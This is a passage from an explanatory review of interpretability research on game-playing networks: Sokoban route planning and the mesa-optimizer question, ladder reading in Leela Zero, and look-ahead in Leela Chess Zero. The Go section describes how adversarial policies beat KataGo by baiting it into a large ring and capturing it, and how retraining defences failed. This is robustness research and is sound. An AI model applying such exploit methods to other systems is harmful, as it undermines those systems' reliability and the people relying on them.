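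I would count this as search under the 2024 definition, because the network generates competing partial routes, tests them against obstacles and keeps the strongest. It is quite unlike the search in chess programs, which score the outcome of each line and compare the scores. The 2024 paper reported its negative conclusion with low confidence, and that caution was justified.

### The mesa-optimizer claim

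The path-channel paper answers the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist "in the affirmative" and presents the DRC as an example. Taufeeque and colleagues had already called the network a mesa-optimizer in *Pacing Outside the Box*, before this evidence was available, but in their paper on the same network they doubted that it searched at all. These positions were hard to reconcile, because a mesa-optimizer searches by definition. The path-channel study resolves much of the conflict by showing competition between routes.

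A mesa-optimizer also needs an internal objective. Taufeeque and colleagues locate it in the path activity, and argue that it differs harmlessly from the training reward. Path activity does not depend on route length, so it does not measure expected reward, which is lower for longer routes because each step was penalized. The network still usually takes the shorter route, because the extension kernels add only a few squares per tick and a short route is the first to connect.

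One test of how the network chooses between routes used a level with a route of 13 squares and another of 7. The test placed both routes in the network's starting state, each two squares short of completion. The network completed both and kept the longer one, whose last stretch arrived with higher activity because it was straight. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network kept the shorter one. It therefore chose the route closer to completion, regardless of total length, and straightness decided the tie.

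This demonstration does not establish that the network has a different goal from the one it was trained on. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on, also finds shortest routes without assigning a value to length. It finds them because of the order in which it explores. Few people would conclude from this that finding short routes is not part of the algorithm's goal. One could equally say that the DRC's objective includes short routes and that the extension kernels implement that part of it.

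The choice between these descriptions matters because the idea of a mesa-optimizer depends on distinguishing the objective from the procedure that pursues it. In a chess program, a programmer can replace the function that scores positions and leave the search unchanged. In the DRC, the same kernels extend routes, carry information about obstacles and produce the preference for short routes. The network may well have a separate estimate that reflects length, since its critic has to predict the remaining reward. The researchers suspect that the critic counts active squares in the path channels, but they did not test this. The choice between routes does not appear to use the critic's estimate.

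The evidence is stronger for a simpler internal goal of connecting boxes to targets. Targets start routes, obstacles remove them, and completing a connection stabilises a route against competing routes. Bush and colleagues argued for the same goal using the levels without an agent, where the network still drew routes from boxes to targets although nothing could push the boxes and no reward was available. That result is consistent with an internal goal, but kernels that respond automatically to a box and a target would also produce it.

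On this reading, the DRC is a mesa-optimizer in a limited sense. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* similarly describes its small maze network as "technically a learned optimizer" because it could connect any two points in a maze, but says the network's range of goals is too narrow to reveal much about more capable systems. The Sokoban network is a more interesting case, since it acts on its plans, abandons blocked routes and chooses between open ones. Its goal is still built into the filters that recognise targets, and whether its parts could serve another task is a separate question. The Sokoban study shows that model-free training can produce a procedure that looks for routes to a goal, but it does not show a case in which that goal leads the agent to do something its trainers would not want.

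## Reading ladders in a Go network

In Go, the right move can depend on a ladder, a chase that runs for dozens of moves across the board. Strong Go networks often judge ladders correctly in a single pass. A 2023 study of the program Leela Zero traced much of this judgement to something simpler than the long look-ahead it resembles.

### A forced chase

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. The empty points directly beside a stone are its liberties. Connected stones of one colour form a group and share their liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one.

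In a ladder, the attacker leaves a group with one liberty. The defender extends to that point and gains another liberty or two, the attacker cuts the group back to one, and the defender has to extend again. In this diagram Black (B) is chasing White (W), whose only liberty is the point marked *:

```
. . . B . .
. . B W * .
. B W W B .
B W W B . .
. B B . . .
```

Suppose the first white stone stands in the fourth row and fourth column from the lower left corner. If no other stones are in the way, the chase ends in the far corner, where Black captures the whole group on move 59. But if White already has a stone in the tenth row and tenth column, the group connects to it on move 22 and escapes with three liberties. Go players call such a stone a ladder breaker. Black has to notice it before starting, because a failed ladder leaves a trail of weak black stones. In the forum thread *How LZ reads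 out ladders*, xela, an Australian Go player, notes that reading a ladder can take about 60 moves.

Following the chase move by move would require looking many moves ahead but searching few alternatives, because almost every move is forced. Since the staircase runs along a diagonal, a network could instead check whether a white stone lies on that diagonal, without representing any of the moves that lead there.

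Ladders have long troubled Go programs. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, lists ladder status among the inputs AlphaGo's network received for each point, so the network did not have to work it out. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), on a reimplementation of AlphaZero, reports that the network learned ladder moves slowly and never fully mastered them. Facebook AI (2019), which built the system, noted that beginners typically understand ladders and that human players commonly look 30 or more moves ahead.

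### The breaker channel in Leela Zero

Haoxing Du, then an intern at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, chose the Go program Leela Zero (not the chess engine Leela Chess Zero) because its network gets no ready-made information about ladders. The network's input contains only the stones from the last eight turns and the colour to move. It has 40 blocks of two convolutional layers each, with 256 channels, and it learned to predict the moves that a tree search preferred. Du studied the network without search.

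Each block adds its results to the activations it receives, so information can stay in one channel for many blocks. Du found channels that held the positions of a player's stones throughout the network, and found that channel 166 resembled the final choice of move. To see how that choice developed, she fed each block's output into the layers that normally compute the policy. The moves the final policy favoured already stood out by block 10, but the full output came close to the final policy only after block 30.

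For ladders, Du built 50 pairs of boards, one with a breaker and one without. Black was always the attacker and had the next move. The average log probability of continuing the ladder was −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, which correspond to probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%. She then patched activations from the breaker board into the clear board and calculated

effect = (patched − clear) / (breaker − clear),

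where each term is a log probability. An effect of 0% means that the patch made no difference. At 100%, the network rates the ladder move on the clear board as low as if a breaker were there.

Patching one channel, number 118, in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9%. Applied to the averages above, this effect lowers the probability of continuing the ladder from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. The rest of the computation was much less concentrated. Du identified 154 combinations of block and channel that help produce the signal in channel 118, but together they accounted for only 31.5% of the difference between the boards. After the first five blocks, the information spread along many paths.

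Channel 118 seems to detect a white stone further along the diagonal, whether or not there is a ladder. When Du moved one black stone to remove the ladder, the network's preferred moves changed completely, but channel 118's activity hardly changed. If the channel were simulating the ladder, its activity should have changed too.

The speed of the signal is also evidence against simulation. Information can travel only two points per block, and in one of Du's examples it needed at least four blocks to get from the breaker, about eight points away, to the ladder move. The breaker affected the network's judgement almost as soon as the signal could arrive. A ladder takes four moves to advance one point diagonally, so the chase would last about 30 moves, and the network would have to simulate about eight of them in every block to finish in that time. A network might represent the whole staircase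 at once, much as the Sokoban network extends several routes in the same tick, but Du's experiments did not test for this.

The network was also much worse at judging ladders when the staircase already on the board was shorter or longer than the two lengths Du used. She attributes the poor results on long staircases to training, since players almost never play out a losing ladder. But a longer staircase leaves fewer moves before the breaker, so it should, if anything, be easier for a network that followed the chase.

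The study therefore found a specialised detector and no simulated moves, but it covers only part of how Leela Zero reads ladders. A signal can travel only about ten points by the fifth block, so a breaker on the far side of the board must act through some later mechanism. Du used single stones as breakers, the simplest kind, and examined one of the four diagonal directions in detail. The other three appear to have similar early channels.

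A later test suggests that smaller convolutional networks learn less about ladders. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) froze a ten-block network trained on human games and trained an extra output to predict whether the defender would escape. The output was right in 59% of cases, on a set where half the defenders escaped. This somewhat understates its accuracy, because the researchers counted uncertain answers as wrong. A network that also had transformer layers, which can relate distant points directly, reached 80%. A signal can only just cross the board in ten convolutional blocks, which leaves few layers to process it.

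### Large circular groups

Go programs that easily beat professionals can fail in positions that a beginner might handle. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo using 4,096 tree-search visits, or simulations, per move. KataGo is already superhuman with a few hundred visits. The attacker itself plays like a novice and loses to human amateurs.

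The attacker first builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that form a large ring. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one game, KataGo could have saved its ring with a simple move as late as move 188. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

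David Wu, KataGo's creator, thinks the network miscounts liberties. Since convolutional layers work locally, the network may count by passing a running total from each stone to its neighbours. This works for groups that branch like a tree. But in a ring, the total can come back to where it started and be added again. If a ring has four liberties, one lap gives four, a second gives eight, and the group looks safe. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general idea. When he edited positions to break the ring but kept the other important features, the error disappeared.

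Wang and colleagues found a related pattern in KataGo when they compared its activations on two boards that differed by a single stone, which determined whether the ring was complete. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. Retraining on ring positions changed the same channels, which links them to the weakness but does not show how they produce the error.

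Leela Zero shares the weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against it, even though the attacker's search modeled Leela Zero as KataGo. Top professionals almost never beat Leela Zero at that setting. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert Go player, learned the method from the attacker's games and beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. According to *Human games*, a collection of the game records, he also won six of nine games against it at 4,096 visits. Wu checked the networks of Leela Zero and two other programs directly and found that they badly misjudged the same kinds of positions.

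### Attempts to train the weakness away

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon lost almost every game. But after more training against the improved program, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and tried two other defences. One was nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The other replaced the convolutional network with a transformer. New attackers beat all of them with rings:

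| Program | Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More training on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Retrained 2022 KataGo | Nine rounds against new attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | Different architecture | 65,536 | 78% |

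The rows come from different attackers and amounts of search, so they can't be used to rank the defences. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work, reports that search did help, with the attacker's success against the December 2023 network falling from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Defending against a known attack was also fairly easy, but a ring of a different size, or with a different group inside it, could defeat the program again, although a human would find these variants about equally easy to handle.

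The transformer result weakens Wu's argument that convolution is partly to blame, since a transformer does not have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. His other explanation, that training contains too few examples, fits the result better. He estimates that large rings in real danger occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so ordinary training puts little pressure on a network to learn a more complicated count. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program trains only against itself and may never face an opponent that exploits the mistake.

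Ju and colleagues had more success with their mixed network, which lost 24% of games that began with a ring already on the board, compared with 70% for the convolutional network. But they tested it only against the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost 2.5% of its games to that attacker, at 512 visits, before they trained a new attacker against the transformer. The mixed network might also do much worse against an attacker trained to beat it.

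These tests go up to May 2024. According to KataGo's more recent release notes, its networks are still improving, so current ones may be harder to beat.

### Search programs make the same mistake

The ring failures suggest that Go networks judge groups with methods that work on common shapes but not on every shape the rules allow. Similarly, Leela Zero's judgement of ladders got worse at unfamiliar lengths. In both cases the network seems to have learned something narrower than the rule a human would state, even though it plays extremely well.

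A network with such gaps may still be able to look ahead. KataGo with tree search looks ahead, and it still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits per move. The traps were not especially deep. In a sample of 25 of the attacker's wins at that setting, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and gave it 1 billion visits to find a winning move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

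If KataGo's network rates an endangered ring as safe, the search it guides is likely to use few simulations on the moves that would save the ring. More search can eventually reach the capture and correct the error. In eight of ten positions from games lost at 1,600 visits, 500,000 visits were enough to find a winning move. A network that looked ahead internally could fail in the same way if it used the same faulty count to judge the positions its moves led to.

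## Look-ahead in a chess policy network

The most detailed evidence that a board-game network represents its own future moves comes from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. In the experiments below, researchers ran the engine's policy network without its search program, so the network chose each move in a single pass. But unlike the Sokoban agents, the network had learned from the output of a search program.

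### Training on a search program's move counts

Leela's training games come from self-play, with Monte Carlo tree search choosing the moves for both sides. The search counts how many of its simulations start with each legal move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how the policy network learns from these counts. Dividing each count by the total gives a target probability q(a) for every move a, and training adjusts the network's own probabilities π(a) to reduce the cross-entropy

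L = −Σ q(a) log π(a).

Suppose 600 of 800 simulations start with a knight move, 160 with a queen move and 40 with a pawn move. The targets are then 75%, 20% and 5%. If the network had given these moves 30%, 60% and 10%, training would raise the knight move's score and lower the other two, each in proportion to the gap between its target and the network's probability.

Leela's network gets a training target for every legal move, based on a search that has already tried many continuations. The actor-critic rule used for the Sokoban agents provides much less information, because it evaluates only the action the agent took. Game results still matter in Leela's training, because the network's second output, the value head, learns to predict them and guides the search.

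This training directly favours any computation that predicts what a search would conclude. The network is given only the search's final counts, not the lines it examined, so it still had to develop its own way of predicting those counts. Even so, look-ahead is less surprising here than in an agent trained on reward alone, and weaker evidence about what model-free training can produce.

### One token for each square

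Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It processes the board as 64 tokens, one for each square, just as a language model processes text as a sequence of tokens. Each layer updates a list of 768 numbers for every square.

Squares exchange information through attention heads, of which each layer has 24. A head computes a 64 × 64 table of weights A, in which each row adds up to 1. Square i then receives

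Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where vⱼ is a message that depends on the activations at square j. If the entry for g6 and h4 is 0.6, the message from h4 makes up 60% of what g6 receives from that head. Information can therefore cross the whole board in one layer, whereas in Leela Zero, the Go program, it could travel only two points per block.

The input shows where each type of piece stands. It also lists, for every square, which other squares some piece could reach from there in one move, so the network does not have to learn this part of the rules. The network scores each possible move using only the final activations of the source square, where the piece starts, and the target square, where it lands. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that the network might also store later moves on their own squares.

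The original network received earlier positions from the game as well as the current one. The researchers retrained it slightly to play from the current position alone, so they could alter a board without inventing a history for it. The retrained network was as strong as the original.

### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, and Black has to capture it with a pawn. The capture opens the column at the edge of the board, and White's rook gives checkmate by moving from d4 to h4. Each player's turn counts as one move here, so the rook's move is the third. The sequence is the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides.

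Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning first move and a principal variation of at least three moves. They kept the puzzles that met three conditions:

| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A much smaller network gives each of the player's moves a probability of 10% or less | Exclude puzzles that simple heuristics can solve |
| Leela gives each of the player's moves at least 50% | Make sure there is a known line to look for inside the network |
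| The smaller network gives the opponent's reply at least 50% | Keep lines in which the reply is predictable |

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. The researchers chose the cut-offs by looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them to improve later results.

These conditions make look-ahead easier to detect, but they also limit the conclusions. The experiments cannot show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play, or what it does in puzzles it fails. The smaller network has 390,000 parameters, about 280 times fewer than Leela, so Leela might solve puzzles that the smaller network fails by using better heuristics that only a large network has room for, rather than by looking ahead. But none of the conditions refers to Leela's internal activity, so the selection does not guarantee signs of look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues later found similar signs in puzzles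 where the network computes the solution but overrides it.

To make the second board for activation patching, the researchers generated a few hundred small changes to each position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept a change only if Leela's probability for the winning move fell below 10% while the smaller network's probability for it hardly fell. They also rejected changes that made the position much better for the player, since these often just created an even stronger move. Of the remaining boards, they used the one that changed the smaller network's move probabilities least.

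### Patching the third move's square

Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time and measured the effect on the winning move's log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle from any of the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. These effects averaged 0.55. The size of the corresponding fall in probability depends on where the move starts:

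| Patched square | Fall in log odds | New probability, from 50% | New probability, from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third move's target | 1.88 | 13% | 58% |
| Strongest other square | 0.55 | 37% | 84% |

The comparison is strict because the strongest of the 61 squares can differ from puzzle to puzzle. The third move's target square still had more than three times that square's effect.

The order in which squares matter across the layers also fits look-ahead. In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6, which lies between the rook's destination and Black's king. In the early layers, patching h6 has the largest effect. In the middle layers, the most important square is h4, where the rook would land, and in the late layers it is g6, the target of the knight move Leela has to choose. The same order appears on average across all the puzzles. The network seems to first work out how the change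 affects the later move, then use the result to judge the immediate one.

It is unsurprising that h6 matters at the start, since the two boards differ only there, and that g6 matters at the end, since the knight move's score depends on it. The main finding is that h4 matters in between. The researchers found a similar result when they measured the value head's estimate of Leela's chance of winning instead of the winning move's probability.

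### Attention head L12H12

Information at h4 can affect the choice of the knight move only if it reaches g6 or the knight's starting square. The researchers patched the network's 360 attention heads one at a time, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's.

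This weight is one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network. Setting it to zero lowered the winning move's log odds by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to below 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights all at once had a much smaller effect.

Still, the effect was smaller than 1.5 in most puzzles, and the head seems to do something narrower than carry back future moves in general. In the knight puzzle, Black captures on the square where the knight has just landed, so the first two moves share a target square. The same was true of 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. Many of these puzzles involve sacrifices, which the smaller network probably finds difficult.

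When Jenner and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, nearly all their effects were weaker in puzzles where the first two moves had different targets. In those puzzles, the result for L12H12 reversed, and removing the other 4,095 weights did more damage than removing the one from the third move's target to the first move's. The main figures for this head therefore depend heavily on the excess of sacrifices. The patching results for the third move's square depend on it less, since their general pattern was the same in both groups.

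Other heads seem to help compute the consequences of the third move. The researchers found 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. If the third move brings a rook to a square, the rook heads could pass information from that square to the squares the rook would then attack.

The test removed the attention weights that carry information out of the third move's target square, in the heads for the matching piece. It kept the link to the piece's starting square so that the network could still represent the move. All the puzzles were longer than three moves, so the third move had further consequences. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Cutting the same links in heads for other pieces, or the links from a random square, had little effect.

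This experiment provides broader evidence than the one on L12H12 because it affected many more puzzles. Its controls also make general damage to the network an unlikely explanation, since the effect depended on both the square and the type of piece that would arrive there.

### Reading the third move with a probe

The probe for the third move copies the way an attention head compares two squares. It receives the target square t₁ of the first move and gives every square y on the board the score

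(U h(y)) · (V h(t₁)) + c,

where h is the list of activations at a square, and training sets the matrices U and V and the constant c. The square with the highest score is the predicted target of the third move. A second probe, which the researchers trained separately, then predicts where the piece comes from.

On puzzles held back from training, the first probe predicted the correct target 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, while guessing among the 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time. The probe could therefore get some of its accuracy from the position alone, but most of it depended on what the trained network had computed.

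But a random network is a fairly weak baseline. Any trained chess network would mark squares that matter in the current position, such as those where a piece could give check, and a probe might use these marks to guess the third move. Training the same probe on the smaller network that failed these puzzles would have been a harder test. The puzzle selection also makes the probe's task easier, because Leela had to give the third move a probability of at least 50% after the first two moves were played. The 92% therefore applies to lines that are unusually easy to predict once the first move is known.

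Together, the probe, patching and attention experiments are strong evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles, much stronger than any one of them would be alone.

### Longer lines and different kinds of puzzle

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer lines. Cruz grouped puzzles by the squares on which their moves end. In a "112" puzzle such as the knight sacrifice, the first two moves end on the same square and the third ends elsewhere. In a "123" puzzle, all three squares differ. The effect of patching the third move's square varied between groups:

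| Group | What happens | Effect of the third move's square |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, then the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
| 123 | All three moves end on different squares | Moderate |
| 122 | The player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | Weak |

The same order held for the fifth move, depending on how it related to the third and fourth. In some longer puzzles, L12H12 carried information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's square. This suggests that the network reuses part of its machinery to look different numbers of moves ahead, instead of learning separate rules for the third and fifth moves. Cruz lists several groups that do not fit this account.

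The seventh move seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. Cruz tested it on 2,200 puzzles, with looser selection rules because few puzzles were long enough. Patching the move's square usually had a small effect, and in the group that Cruz examined most closely, a probe predicted the move only slightly better than a probe on a random network did. Cruz counts both sides' moves, so the seventh move is the player's fourth.

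The network uses different mechanisms in different positions. L12H12 had the largest effect of any head in three-move 112 puzzles, but no head stood out in the 122 and 123 groups. L12H12 also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, played a similar role in longer puzzles without checkmate. A general procedure that played out moves one by one would be less likely to depend on such distinctions. Leela's look-ahead seems closer to a set of related methods for common tactical situations, some of which work at more than one look-ahead distance.

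### The opponent's missing reply

Looking ahead in a two-player game means considering the opponent's reply, but neither study found that the square where the reply lands had much direct effect on Leela's choice. In most of the puzzles Jenner and colleagues selected, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, so patching cannot separate their effects. But the effect was also missing when the squares differed.

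Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to need much computation. This is plausible because they kept only puzzles in which even the small network found the reply likely. They also point out that hiding the opponent's best reply does not necessarily make the player's first move look worse. If White attacks a piece and Black's only defence disappears from the calculation, the attack looks better, so the log odds of the correct move would not fall.

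The second explanation fits the knight sacrifice less well. White's rook can give checkmate only after Black's pawn captures the knight, so a network that didn't keep track of the capture would have no basis for choosing the sacrifice.

The network does contain information about the opponent's replies. Cruz's probes decoded both the second and fourth moves with high accuracy, although the fourth was harder to decode than the player's own fifth. Part of the accuracy on the second move may come from the position itself, because probes on a random network also did relatively well on that move. The network may store replies across several squares, which patching one square at a time would miss, or it may represent them without using them much.

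This gap matters because all the main experiments used lines with one predictable reply. They show that Leela connects its present move to its own later moves, but not that it checks several possible defences and rejects a move because one of them works, which is a large part of calculation in chess.

### Two candidate moves at once

Cruz also looked for signs that Leela compares lines, using puzzles in which the network gave two different first moves at least 30% probability each and predicted both continuations with confidence. The two lines also had to use different squares for their first and third moves, and neither could be an immediate checkmate combination. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles qualified, and the published patching results cover four groups of 36 to 111 puzzles.

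Patching the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This would happen if the network compared the two lines, but it could also happen without any comparison. Leela's move probabilities must add up to 100%, so lowering one move's score raises the probability of the rest.

For example, suppose moves A and B each have a probability of 45%, and the other moves share the remaining 10%. If patching lowers B's score by 0.5 and leaves A's unchanged, B's weight falls from 0.45 to about 0.27, and rescaling raises A's probability to 55%. Cruz's experiment therefore gives evidence that later moves affect the scores of two candidates, but the competition between them may take place only at the output.

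The attention results fit this simpler explanation. Head L12H12 carried information from the third move to the first within each line, but carried little between the two lines.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar separation in BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. They broke its activity down into features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as the player's own pawn or a square that an enemy rook defends. For each of the two most likely moves in a position, they identified the 100 features that most influenced its probability. On average, the two sets shared 7.05% of their combined features, or about 13 of the 100 in each set. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap fell to 1.63%, or about three shared features.

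Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move far more than those for the other move, so BT4 seems to assess its candidate moves in parallel. But a network that judged each move by heuristics could show the same pattern, especially since Leela's final stage scores each move from its start and end squares. Lin and colleagues found the earlier look-ahead pattern in one of their examples, but their overlap figures do not measure how often the separate computations involve future moves.

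The network scores several candidate moves, with later moves contributing to at least some of the scores, and picks the candidate with the highest score. This counts as search under a loose version of the definition in the first section, but there is no evidence so far that Leela follows each candidate through different replies and passes the results back, as a tree search does.

One position analysed by Lin and colleagues shows how far BT4 can be from reliable search. White has a queen move that gives immediate checkmate, which a program searching one move ahead would find and play. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture. When the researchers removed White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, the probability of the queen move rose to 91.7%. Switching off the feature that detects this pawn raised it to 90.6%. They traced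 the low original probability to the network putting too much weight on defence. The network evidently weighs an immediate win against other features of the position.

### Recognising a combination or working it out

Strong chess players know many combinations by heart. A player who has often seen the knight sacrifice may recognise, without playing through the moves, that it works when the queen cuts off the king's escape and the rook can reach h4. A network with this skill would need information about h4 to judge the sacrifice, so patching h4 would damage its choice of move, and a probe could learn to predict that the rook will land there.

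Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot settle whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. There is also no sharp line between the two. A rule about a rook reaching exactly h4 is a memorised pattern, but a rule that covers any piece, any square and any legal reply would amount to a procedure for looking ahead. The piece-movement heads and the reuse of L12H12 for later moves suggest that Leela has learned something fairly general, but its dependence on sacrifices and checkmates suggests that it is still well short of a general procedure.

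Unfamiliar positions could help show how general the look-ahead mechanism is. Cruz wanted puzzles in which two different first moves each led to checkmate on the player's next turn after a sacrifice, but found none among the four million on Lichess, so the network's training data may not have included such positions. In one simple puzzle that Cruz built by hand, Leela chose neither checkmate. L12H12 still gave most weight to the squares involved in the two combinations, but its response was weak. After Cruz changed the position to make competing rook moves less attractive, Leela preferred the checkmates and the head responded much more strongly. The mechanism therefore worked to some extent on a kind of position that was probably new to the network, but it did not reliably lead to the winning move. A larger study could train a network on games that exclude one type of combination and check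 whether it still finds that combination.

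## Chess puzzles the network solves internally but answers wrongly

Jenner and colleagues left open how Leela combines look-ahead with simple heuristics. In some puzzles the two seem to conflict. The winning move ranks first partway through the network, with look-ahead supporting it, but the final layer switches to a safer but worse move.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, first reported that Leela finds some solutions and then drops them. The November 2026 version, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adds experiments on why this happens.

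### A move from every layer

The researchers number Leela's 15 layers 0 to 14. Each layer has an attention sublayer, followed by a feed-forward sublayer that processes each square separately. Each sublayer changes the activations h at a square as follows:

new h = LayerNorm(2.34 × h + sublayer output),

where LayerNorm rescales the numbers to a standard range.

To see which move the network favours after layer 5, for example, the researchers set the output of every later sublayer to zero. The activations then pass through only the remaining rescaling steps before the network's usual final stage turns them into move probabilities. This is a version of the logit lens, a technique for interpreting language models.

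Another approach is to train a separate decoder for each layer. But such decoders learn to reproduce the final output, so they would tend to hide the disagreements the researchers wanted to find. The logit lens may also be inaccurate, because Leela's final stage was never trained to decode the middle layers.

The researchers entered the policy from each layer in a tournament:

| Policy read after | Rating |
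|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

Layers 6 to 11 together add only 124 Elo points, while the final layer alone adds almost 600. That last gain corresponds to an expected score of about 97% against the policy from layer 13, so the final layer's changes must usually be improvements.

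The network's ranking of moves also changes late. In 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, it had little correlation with the final ranking until about layer 12.

### A checkmate that disappears

A forgotten puzzle is one in which the correct first move has the highest probability at some earlier layer but not in the final output. In the main example, Black can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen. The probabilities of the leading moves change as follows:

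| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 with check (correct) | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes on h2 with check | 23.8% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen takes on g3 with check | 15.0% | 6.3% | 2.3% | 11.0% | 0.2% |
| Queen retreats to c8 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen retreats to d7 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

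Leela ends up retreating the queen to c8, after which its value head gives Black a 98.9% chance of losing. With the capture on f1 instead, the value head gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning.

The correct move already leads after layer 0, when the network has had almost no chance to look ahead. The second- and third-ranked moves are also queen captures with check, so this early lead probably reflects a simple preference for captures and checks. Layer 12 provides better evidence that the network solves the puzzle. The correct capture rises to 88.3% there, while the other two fall to about 3% or less, and the layer contains L12H12, the head that carries information back from the third move.

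A puzzle can count as forgotten whether or not the network worked out its solution. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a crude preference for forcing moves could rank some of these opening moves first at an early layer. Other experiments are needed to show that the network worked out a solution.

### The collection of forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues started from about 900,000 Lichess puzzles and selected difficult ones much as Jenner and colleagues had. They kept only those where Leela gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and, for comparison, 23,601 that Leela solved.

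Sacrifices are over-represented among the forgotten puzzles. A solution counted as a sacrifice if the player's material fell below its starting value at any point in the line. In 68.3% of forgotten puzzles, Leela replaced the solution with a quiet move.

The moves the network chooses instead are not always blunders. In one puzzle, a winning rook sacrifice falls from 88% probability after layer 10 to 12% in the final output, and the two rook moves that overtake it lead to roughly level positions. In another, a queen sacrifice that forces mate finishes with 35.99%, just behind a pawn move with 36.12%.

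Forgotten puzzles are less common in an ordinary sample. The steering results described below imply that a general set of 10,000 puzzles contains about 450 of them. Leela failed about 1,140 of the 10,000, so forgetting accounts for roughly 40% of its failures.

In most forgotten puzzles, the network seems to lose the correct move in its last step, the feed-forward sublayer of the final layer. Just before that step, after the final layer's attention sublayer, the correct move ranked first in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles. It ranks first in none of them at the end. Four other Leela networks of various sizes also have forgotten puzzles, so the pattern does not come from one unusual training run.

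### Look-ahead in forgotten puzzles

Leela might fail these puzzles because its look-ahead breaks down. To check, the researchers repeated the three main experiments by Jenner and colleagues.

Activation patching on the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect on the correct move's log odds, even though Leela no longer chose that move. The researchers counted a puzzle as showing look-ahead if patching this square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. Of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the test, 85.9% met this standard.

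In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, removing L12H12's single attention weight from the third move's target square to the first move's did more damage than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the checkmate example, removing that one weight lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead signal therefore still supported the correct move in the final output, but too weakly to make it the top choice.

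The probe for the third move was up to 79% accurate on forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% on solved ones. Part of this gap may come from the positions themselves, because probes trained on a random network also did worse on forgotten puzzles.

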